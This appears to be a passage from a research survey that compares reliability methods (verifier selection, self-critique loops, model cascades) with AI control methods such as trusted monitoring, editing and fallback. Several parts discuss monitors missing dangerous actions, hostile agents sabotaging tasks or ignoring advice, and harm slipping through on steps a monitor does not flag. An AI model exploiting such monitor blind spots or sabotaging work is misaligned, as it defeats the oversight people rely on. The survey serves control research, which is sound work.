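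Unlike the trained critics for coding agents, this selector needed no training. First, a model read the issue and one patch and voted on whether the patch resolved it. The selector discarded patches without enough votes. GPT-5.4 nano then compared the remaining patches in pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the model chose it both times. The patch with the most wins became the final answer.

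The gain of 9.4 points slightly overstates the effect of selection. The 67.0% baseline came from a separate run, and a random pick from the same eight patches was correct 68.4% of the time, so selection added 8.0 points. The 76.4% was also the best result among six settings for the first stage, though the worst still reached 75.8%. There are other reasons for caution about scores on this benchmark. For example, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not work reliably on its systems.

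Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 76.4% at $1.05 per problem. GPT-5.4 nano, using a selector with three votes per pair, scored 76.2% at $1.10. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that the costs come from different setups, but the small model seems to have matched the larger one for a similar price. This is consistent with the limit described by Stroebl and colleagues, which depends on the quality of the checker and of the model's first attempts. GPT-5.4 nano started from a fairly high success rate, and its selector was good at telling patches apart.

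By this point, more attempts or better selection could have added little. Doubling the attempts from eight to 16 raised coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one more problem. The selector missed 118 problems, but on 105 of them none of the eight patches was correct, so a perfect selector would have solved only 13 more.

### Why more samples are not enough

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that generating more answers does not necessarily make the right one easier to recognise. Suppose a bug has ten possible repairs, nine of which work, and a model proposes all ten equally often. The samples look the same whichever repair is broken, so even a million of them cannot show which one to avoid. The selector needs a signal that depends on whether the answer is correct, which can come from running the code, a proof checker or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

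Running code is one source of this signal, but not the only one. The selector that reached 76.4% read the issue and the patches without running any code. The proof also describes an extreme case. In practice, right answers often agree with each other more than wrong ones do, so majority voting can help pick them out, although it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake.

Better information can help a selector choose more successfully from the same candidates. With patches from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, giving the selector access to the code repository raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a program that checks plans exactly raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. The language-model selector did equally well but used about six times as many tokens. A poor signal can make results worse. On CommonGen, where a model must write text containing required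 concepts, choosing by pairwise comparison lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

Asking the same checker for more votes brought no benefit for GPT-5.4 nano, where three votes per pair gave 76.2% and 15 votes gave 75.9%. If every vote were independent, enough votes would make even a weak preference reliable. When each independent comparison picks the right answer with probability ½ + σ, the chance that a majority of r votes is wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²).

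*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows why repeated checks can fail. If a checker accepts a particular wrong answer more often than not, a majority vote of many checks will almost certainly accept it. In one example, 40% of answers are right, and the checker accepts about 47% of wrong answers on a single check but 60% under a majority vote. The ceiling on accuracy from repeated sampling is the share of accepted answers that are right. If each right answer has a 60% chance of passing a single check, voting raises the acceptance of right answers to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. If the checker instead always accepts 90% of right answers and always rejects the rest, voting doesn't change which right answers it accepts, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

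For a similar reason, adding more tests may not help if whoever wrote them misunderstood the task. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a selector chose among 64 programs using tests written by a model that shared a false assumption about the problem. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the selector failed to choose a correct program when one was available on one benchmark, and reduced these failures modestly on another.

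*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares repeated self-review with a more informative check that involves running the code. When an agent repeatedly reviewed its own repairs, 78–85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. The alternative is to run a test of the reported fault with and without the repair. A test that passes both times earns no credit because it provides no evidence that the repair did anything.

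### Combining and calibrating checkers

Several checkers may be better than one if they make different mistakes, but it is hard to know which to trust without labelled answers. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from how often the checkers agree. If two checkers make independent errors, they agree more often than chance only to the extent that both track which answers are correct. Agreement among three or more can therefore show how accurate each one is, provided most are better than chance.

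Checkers based on language models tend to make the same mistakes, so this estimate can be badly wrong. FUSE reduces the problem by converting each checker's scores to yes or no, with cut-offs chosen to make the errors look as independent as possible. It then uses the estimated accuracies to fit a weighted combination of the original scores.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Lee and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. An answer picked at random was right 42.3% of the time. Picking by a simple average of the checkers' scores raised this to 57.6%, and picking by FUSE, another way of combining the scores, raised it to 64.4%. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 75.3% of the questions, so FUSE closed two-thirds of the gap between picking at random and finding a right answer whenever there was one.

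FUSE helped far less on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, with 50 answers to each question from Gemini 3 Pro. Picking an answer at random scored 52.1%, simple averaging scored 51.4%, and FUSE scored 54.3%. A perfect selector would have scored 100%, because Lee and colleagues had removed every question without a correct answer among the 50. FUSE therefore closed less than 5% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Combining checkers seems to help little when the questions are too hard for all of them.

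Calibrated scores help a system decide when to stop or return no answer. If a right answer has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm c, returning an answer is worthwhile only when its probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). If the harm is four times the benefit, that probability must be above 80%. A system can apply this rule only if its scores can be read as probabilities.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) improved a verifier's calibration by scoring all the candidates together, which lets the verifier use the similarities between them. On mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of choosing among 64 answers by up to 6% over strong alternatives. An early-stopping version matched the best accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time. These tests used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the gains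 may differ for stronger models.

A few dependable checks may matter more than how scores are combined. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, rejected any candidate that failed a required check, such as running correctly, and ranked the rest on softer qualities. Combining required checks with a choice among several candidates produced the largest gains. Having a model adjust the weights of the softer scores for each task did not measurably help, because the candidates that passed had very similar scores.

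Developers can also repair the checker. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how researchers searched for wrong patches that passed the tests in SWE-Gym. Models from two families looked for inputs on which each patch failed, and the researchers turned the confirmed failures into 493 new tests covering 143 tasks. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches identified as wrong. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12, so some of the new tests may reject acceptable work.

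### Better checkers serve control as well

The formula also applies when a monitor checks for danger. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous action in 1% of attempts, and a monitor passes every harmless action but misses 10% of dangerous ones. Resampling until the monitor passes an action reduces the share of dangerous actions from 1% to about 0.1%, and allowing more attempts cannot reduce it further. A monitor that misses only 1% of dangerous actions would reduce the share to about 0.01%. In control terms, the missed actions are false negatives, but they limit resampling in the same way as a verifier's false positives.

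A better checker helps with both control and reliability when it detects faults that matter to both. On a benchmark that tests programs for correctness and security, Ramesh and Huang's method raised the safety score for generated code by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the method selected among ordinary outputs, not those of a hostile model.

When the checker makes mistakes, taking more samples soon stops improving either control or reliability, so research on better checkers is more likely to advance capabilities than research that only increases the number of attempts. Control also uses extra samples to judge whether an action is suspicious, which engineers who only want a correct answer do not need to do.

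## Critique-and-revise loops compared with trusted editing

A system can repair a faulty output instead of sampling a new one. A critique-and-revise loop alternates between criticizing and revising a draft until it meets a stopping rule, for example that the critic finds nothing more to fix. The model that wrote the draft usually makes the changes, whereas in trusted editing the trusted model makes them.

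### The dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) built the loop from one model and three prompts, without any training. The model wrote a draft, then criticised and revised it for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and feedback. Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. Specific feedback mattered a great deal on some tasks. When reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none.

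The loop barely helped with mathematics. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of its mathematical drafts, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose to five points or more when an outside source identified wrong answers, so the models seem to have been better at fixing errors than at finding them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the critique-and-revise loop without outside help. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They argued that several earlier successes came from the experimental setup. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

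Other experiments had given the critique-and-revise loop more computation than the method it was compared with. Huang and colleagues compared two methods that each used nine responses per question. A debate among three copies of a model reached 83.0%, while a simple majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They also found that some experiments had used poor initial prompts. In a Self-Refine task that required a model to write text including a long list of concepts, a single attempt with a better initial prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

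Later studies measured how often revision repairs a wrong answer and how often it breaks a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open models. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·R − a·H

Revision therefore helps only if R/H is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time gains whenever R is higher than H, but a model that is right 90% of the time gains only if R is more than nine times H. Two of Zhang's results show the effect of starting accuracy, because both models repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though it broke 19.1% of its right answers. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89.3% on a reading test and lost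 1.1 points, although it broke only 5.4% of its right answers.

Whether a model can check its own answers depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, usually gained less than the others.

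These results show that "cannot" in the 2023 paper's title was too strong as a general claim. But Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with single first answers, so the objection about unequal computation still applies. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines revision with resampling by having a model repair several sampled solutions before taking a majority vote.

### A loop for Olympiad proofs

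Proofs are a hard test for a critique loop because a correct final answer is not enough. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same model to write and verify solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. The second step gives the model more room to think, because it could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query and almost always used them all on the first draft. The model then acts as verifier, checking the solution step by step and writing a bug report. Its instructions for this role forbid it to correct anything.

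The verifier sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks sufficient proof. After a critical error, it skips everything that depends on that step. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the report. The author then revises the solution and the verifier checks it again. If the author disagrees with a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a solution only after it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults persist.

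The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report a score of 85.7%, which matches 36 of the 42 available points, although five complete solutions would give 83.3%. MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions, had earlier drawn 32 solutions per problem from each model and let the model choose the best, which gave scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The comparison does not control for computation, because Huang and Yang ran the whole pipeline repeatedly.

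Better evidence comes from a university competition held after the pipeline's code was published. MathArena itself ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, which would have placed third among the 434 human competitors. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. Even this test does not separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra thinking.

Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rate. If the verifier missed a flaw 30% of the time and each check were independent, the flaw would pass all five checks only 0.24% of the time. But a flaw that the verifier consistently misses would still get through, as it would with repeated votes by the same checker.

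In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise its own proofs more accurately. Before this training, the model could repair faults that an outside verifier pointed out, but it tended to call its own flawed proofs correct. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults were real. The quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

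They then trained the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it. The proof's score counted for 0.76 of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for 0.24. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs and rewrote each one in response to eight assessments. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians found that it had solved five of the six Olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

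Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia also writes, checks and revises proofs. During this loop, it searches the web to check theorems and references (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. Developers therefore already have strong reasons to improve critique loops, and a control paper that only proposed having a model review and repair an output would add little to their knowledge.

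### A small critic for a larger agent

In the mathematical systems, the critic was as capable as the author, but control usually has to rely on a weaker overseer. The closest parallel to this in reliability research is *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents during a task.

Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task and the agent's actions so far. It looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, and gives a sentence or two of advice about each one it finds, but does not write code or commands. In one case, an agent's editing command kept inserting duplicates of a method. The critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and suggested another way to rewrite the file. The agent then solved the task.

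Gandhi and colleagues trained the critics in two stages. First, they ran two coding agents on 500 tasks, collected critiques from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and trained the small models to imitate them. After this stage, 29% of a sample of the small critic's advice was correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. In the second stage, the 4B critic wrote ten critiques at each checkpoint, Opus chose the best and worst, and the critic was trained to prefer the better ones. The training tasks came from the same software projects as the test but involved different issues.

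The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each agent solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B critic after both stages | 8B critic after imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
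| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

With the better of the trained critics for each agent, the gains range from 5.6 to 16.0 points. The untrained critic helped much less and made GPT-OSS-120B worse, so adding a second model does not by itself explain the gains. With the trained 8B critic, Qwen3-Next also needed fewer steps, and the total cost per problem fell from about 8 cents to 3.

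Some of the gain came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted an answer in 36% of runs without a critic and 83% with the 8B critic. The critic's messages included a reminder to submit after 100 of the 150 permitted steps. The results for GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini are more persuasive because these agents already submitted answers in at least 95% of runs.

The figures may still overstate the gains somewhat, because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two critique intervals for each configuration. All six agents also started from low scores by current standards. On a benchmark in other programming languages, two agents each gained two points, or six more problems out of 300, according to the paper's results table. Its introduction gives slightly larger gains.

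The critic is small, but its training relied on a model much stronger than the agents it advises. If the only strong teacher available were untrusted, a control researcher using this method would need evidence that the critic had not learned the teacher's unwanted behaviour.

### One retry from feedback

A critique can also lead to a fresh attempt. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had an agent's own model write a small set of judges from the public documentation for its task environment. The judges then stayed fixed, and after each attempt they read the state of the environment as well as the agent's account, so the agent could not pass merely by describing its work convincingly.

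If the first attempt fails, the system condenses the judges' reasons into one instruction and the agent tries again. If the second attempt passes, it replaces the first. If both fail, the second replaces the first only if its score is at least 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This margin keeps an unnecessary retry from replacing a good first attempt.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the system scored 6.0 points higher than the plain agent over five runs of 50 tasks each, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 12.3. In a separate set of runs, the gain was 7.8 points, and removing the second attempt eliminated the entire gain. Removing the second attempt also removed the feedback, so the experiment does not show how much the feedback helped beyond allowing another attempt. The benefit was largest in customer-service tasks, where the agent has to follow a company's policies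 and gets no error message when it breaks one.

The judges were very strict, passing between 6% and 64% of tasks in single runs on four sets of tasks, although the agent had succeeded on 66% to 90%. Most of the resulting retries were unnecessary, but the rule for keeping the better attempt limited the losses. In the three customer-service settings, the system gained between three and nine tasks and lost between one and three. The unnecessary retries still cost money, and Asgari and colleagues did not adjust their comparison for this.

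Keeping the better attempt also requires the system to hold back or undo the other one. This is easy in a simulated shop but harder once an agent has sent a real customer a refund. A control system has the same reason to intervene early, since it may be too late to correct a dangerous action after it has run.

### Who has the last word

Critique-and-revise loops and trusted editing differ mainly in who controls the final output. The table compares these loops with the general form of trusted editing.

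| Method | Who makes the change | What triggers it | How much changes | Can the author revise again? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | The author | Each round of criticism | Any part of the draft | Yes, for up to four rounds | A better score or a reader's preference |
| Huang and Yang | The author | A fault in the bug report | Whatever the proof needs | Yes, until acceptance or rejection | A complete and rigorous proof |
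| Gandhi and colleagues | The agent | Every five or ten steps | The agent's next actions | Yes, throughout the task | The code passes hidden tests |
| Asgari and colleagues | The agent | The judges reject the first attempt | The whole attempt | Once | The task is complete |
| Trusted editing | The trusted model | The output looks suspicious | Ideally only what is needed to remove the danger | Not without another check | The output is safe and still useful |

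In an ordinary critique loop, it makes sense to let the author model decide on the final version, because it is often the most capable model in the system and its critic may be wrong. Huang and Yang's pipeline benefits from letting the author answer mistaken complaints. In control, the author may be dangerous, so the overseers cannot assume that it will use criticism to improve the output. If it revises the work after the trusted model has edited it, they have to treat the result as a new untrusted output.

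The two methods also differ in what triggers a revision. Most critique loops look for any fault that affects quality, and some prompt a revision whether or not there is a fault. Trusted editing responds to suspicion, so it should leave ordinary bugs alone unless they could cause serious harm. A large rewrite by the trusted model would be more likely to remove hidden sabotage but would also discard more of the stronger model's work.

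### When a weaker editor lowers quality

Advice from a weaker model can improve a stronger model's work. In the small-critic experiment, a 4-billion-parameter critic's advice raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 14.4 points. This only partly answers a plausible objection to trusted editing, which is that a weaker model will usually make a stronger model's work worse. The larger agent did all the work in the experiment, so the result does not directly show what would happen if the small model rewrote the agent's code.

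Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of general and detailed advice comes closer to editing. The Qwen3-32B agent solved 40.6% of problems with detailed advice from Opus 4.6, against 26.8% with general advice. In 23 of 50 sampled problems with detailed advice, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from Opus, compared with one case under general advice. Opus was effectively writing part of the solution, and it was good enough for this to help.

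Training the 8B critics on detailed advice worked slightly less well than training them on general advice. Qwen3-32B solved 12.6% of problems instead of 13.8%, and Qwen3-Next solved 24.6% instead of 25.2%, differences of only six and three problems out of 500. Both agents still did better with the detailed-advice critics than with no critic. The results weakly support the idea that a small model is better at advising than at proposing specific changes. They do not show that its specific suggestions lower quality, at least when the agent can ignore them.

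A critic can also help an agent more easily when the agent starts with a low success rate. Suppose the critic spoiled 10% of the runs in which GPT-OSS-120B would have succeeded alone. To produce the observed gain, it must then have rescued about 21% of the others. By Zhang's formula, an agent that started at 76% would lose 2.6 points at the same rates. If the critic spoiled only 5% of the good runs, the stronger agent would gain about one point. Gandhi and colleagues' overall success rates do not show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

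The same formula shows how trusted editing can make the edited outputs worse but do little damage overall. Suppose an author is right 80% of the time, and a trusted editor repairs 10% of wrong outputs and breaks 10% of right ones. Editing everything would lower accuracy by six percentage points. If the editor changes only the 5% of outputs that the monitor flags, and these are right as often as the rest, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. If only 30% of the flagged outputs are right, editing them raises overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the editor's skill and on whether outputs that look dangerous are also more likely to be wrong.

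Zhang tested a similar trigger, a gate trained to decide from a model's first answer whether to ask for a revision. On the reading test, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because he could not confirm that all the tests were independent of the training, but they suggest that a poor trigger can prevent useful revisions.

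It is therefore plausible that weaker editors usually lower quality when a strong author's work is mostly right, but these experiments do not establish it. A direct test would use the same small model to advise an agent in one set of runs and to rewrite its suspicious outputs in another. Advice may well improve ordinary work more, because the stronger agent can ignore bad suggestions. But advice alone cannot replace trusted editing when the agent might be hostile, because a hostile agent could ignore good suggestions too.

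## Handing work to another model: upward for quality, downward for safety

When an output is doubtful, a system can give the work to a different model instead of correcting the output. Cascades pass work up to a stronger model, while trusted fallback usually passes it down to a weaker one. Both need a rule for when to switch and a way to hand over the work.

### Saving money on single questions

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade from commercial language models whose prices differed by up to two orders of magnitude. A small scoring model reads each question and answer and rates the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the rating is above a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it asks the next model. Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to choose three models and their thresholds, aiming for the highest accuracy within a budget.

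One task was to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. The cascade sent each headline to GPT-J, a small model, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can beat its strongest model because weaker models are sometimes right where it is wrong, as happened on about 6% of the headlines. Across three tasks, Chen and colleagues could match the best single model while saving 59% to 98% of its cost.

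A router chooses a model before any model has answered, which avoids paying for a failed first attempt. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model if the probability is above a threshold. They measured the result by the share of the quality gap that the router recovers:

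gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

On a test of open-ended questions, the best router closed half the performance gap between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 while sending only 13.4% of questions to GPT-4, compared with about 49% for random routing. But this router was trained on about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 as well as on human votes. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, routers trained only on human votes did little better than random routing. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions to the training data made them clearly better, so a router seems to need training examples that resemble the questions it will route.

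Later cascades dropped the trained scorer and either had the small model check its own answer or checked whether several answers agreed. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that all these cascades need a full answer from the strong model for every hard case, so they save less when the small model often fails.

### Handing over in the middle of a task

Switching models is harder with agents because each action changes the situation the next model starts from. Handing over to the strong model too early wastes money, but waiting too long may leave it with problems it cannot fix.

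*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a handover system on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. A small open model starts each task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 takes over if the small model seems likely to fail. A manager, also running on a strong model, divides the task into subgoals and checks progress.

To judge the risk of failure, LEASH reads the small model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while choosing an action. It compares them with hidden states recorded during the model's earlier successes and failures. The uncertainty score for a hidden state h is

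u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures)

where d is a distance that allows for how the numbers vary together. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures. The system calculates one score before the first action and another after each action. The small model has already computed these numbers, so checking every step costs very little.

The developer sets the thresholds by deciding what share of tasks to hand over. For example, if half of all tasks should go to Opus and 20% of all tasks go at the start, the later check should hand over 37.5% of the remaining tasks. LEASH sets the later threshold from the highest score in each past task, because a single high score is enough to trigger a handover. A threshold based on the scores of individual steps would usually hand over too many tasks.

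With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, LEASH succeeded on 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each. Opus alone succeeded on 72.9% at about $0.51. The difference in success is too small to mean much, but LEASH cost 19% less. Handing random tasks to Opus at the same cost lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points. Across four small models, LEASH closed 75% to 102% of the gap between the small model and Opus.

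After a handover, the small model computes what its own next action would be every three steps. If its uncertainty is high, the system discards Opus's pending action and reruns Opus with more reasoning effort. This closely resembles a weak trusted monitor overseeing a strong untrusted model, and Wang and colleagues cite research on overseeing misbehaving agents. However, the LEASH observer detects difficult steps rather than dangerous ones, and Opus still chooses the replacement action. A hostile agent could do harm on a step where the small model's uncertainty is low.

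*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) also considers whether the strong model would succeed. The system adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and stalled progress, to estimate the need for a handover, then multiplies that estimate by the strong model's estimated chance of success. If both models would probably fail, it keeps the cheap one. In a simulation, the cheap agent alone succeeded on 44.6% of tasks and the strong one on 84.9%. Handing over permanently at the right moment gave 73.5%, while borrowing the strong model for single steps gave 63.0% at almost the same cost.

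A time limit can also trigger the handoff. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GLM-4.7-Flash up to two hours on each coding problem, then passed unfinished problems to the much larger GLM-4.7, which started from scratch. In a simulation based on recorded runs, this solved 73.4% of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone, and used 16.4% less GPU time. However, the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6.

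The claim that this cascade loses no accuracy depends on a perfect checker. The cascade accepts the small model's patch only if it passes the benchmark's own tests, so with a two-hour limit it solves every problem that either model solved. A company has no such checker for its own work. With a weaker one, the cascade would accept some wrong patches from the small model in place of correct ones from the large model.

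The strong model can also give advice without taking over. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper Claude model does the whole task and consults Opus when it gets stuck. Opus replies with a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. Anthropic reports that adding the advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a multilingual coding benchmark by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. But Sonnet used extended thinking only when it worked alone, so part of the saving may have come from turning thinking off.

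### The arithmetic of switching

Suppose a cheap agent succeeds on 70% of tasks overall, but on only 20% of the 10% of tasks it is least sure of. If those tasks go to a strong agent that succeeds on 60% of them, the overall success rate rises from 70% to 74%, because they now contribute 6 percentage points instead of 2.

Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and a random 10% of all tasks go instead to a weak trusted model that succeeds on 40%. The strong agent's remaining tasks contribute 81 percentage points to the overall success rate and the weak model's contribute 4, so the rate falls from 90% to 85%.

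Both results follow from one formula. If a system moves a share s of the tasks, then

change in success rate = s · (new model's success rate − old model's success rate)

where both success rates are for the tasks that move. The table applies this to the two examples and to three variations, each moving 10% of tasks.

| Tasks that move | Old model's success | New model's success | Change in total |
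|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap agent's least certain tasks, to the strong agent | 20% | 60% | +4 points |
| Random tasks, from the cheap agent to the strong one | 70% | 90% | +2 points |
| Random tasks, from the strong agent to the weak trusted model | 90% | 40% | −5 points |
| Tasks of which the strong agent would sabotage half, to the weak trusted model | 45% | 40% | −0.5 points |
| Random tasks, from the strong agent to an equally capable trusted model | 90% | 90% | 0 |

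A good trigger in a cascade finds tasks where the strong model would do much better, while trusted fallback needs one that finds dangerous work. Replacing dangerous work loses little of value, so most of the loss in quality comes from false alarms on honest work. The size of that loss depends on the monitor's false positive rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks) and the difference in ability between the models.

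### Switching down in practice

The commercial systems most similar to trusted fallback protect against users who misuse a model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors reroute suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

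In these systems, the second model is safer because it is weaker and so can give less help with dangerous tasks. In trusted fallback, weakness is only one possible reason to trust the second model.

Switching to a weaker model preserves much more quality than refusing to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the system was right 93.2% of the time with fallback to a weaker model and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, which includes few such questions, the scores were 75.1% and 74.9%.

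The same article gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The drop may partly reflect differences between the tasks, because the classifiers mostly flagged scientific ones.

Switching models lowers overall performance only slightly if the two models have similar abilities. On Artificial Analysis's general index (2026), Fable 5 with fallback scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. On an earlier version of the index, about 8% of tasks triggered a fallback. If that share still applied and those tasks were typical, switching lowered Fable 5's score by only about a third of a point.

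Anthropic had previously limited models of this class to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, and had made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards. If the classifiers and fallback made the release possible, ordinary users gained about four points over Opus 4.8 and lost a third of a point to switching. Anthropic might have released the model with refusals alone, so the release can be credited only partly to fallback. Still, a safeguard that lowers quality on some requests seems to have helped put a stronger model into general use.

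### Why a good handover upward can be a bad one downward

Permanent handover works well in a cascade but could hurt performance in trusted fallback. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. About 40% of tasks with no harmful steps will then have at least one false alarm. If the trusted model replaces only the flagged step, and each replacement ruins an otherwise successful task 5% of the time, the system loses about 2.5% of its successes. If the trusted model keeps control after the first alarm, it has to finish about 40% of these tasks.

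Anthropic's consumer products use the second arrangement. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Staying on that model matters less in a short conversation than in a long agent task. For control, returning to the untrusted model after one step preserves more of its ability, but the monitor has to keep checking it. A person can also take over, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces permission prompts and control passes to a person after repeated blocks.

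### When the two directions coincide

If the trusted model is as capable as the untrusted one, false alarms don't lower the success rate. In the second example, the rate would stay at 90% instead of falling to 85%. If the trusted model were better at the flagged tasks, the safety measure would raise the success rate, and a company might adopt it for that reason alone.

The most likely reason to still use the untrusted model is price. A company might run a cheap open model whose training it cannot inspect, and keep an expensive model that it trusts for difficult or suspicious steps. Steps flagged for uncertainty and steps flagged for suspicion would then both go to the trusted model, so one switching system could handle both. The usual drawback of safety measures would become wasted money and time, since each false alarm would send a task to an expensive model it did not need. If the trusted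 model were equally capable and just as cheap and fast, the company could use it for everything.

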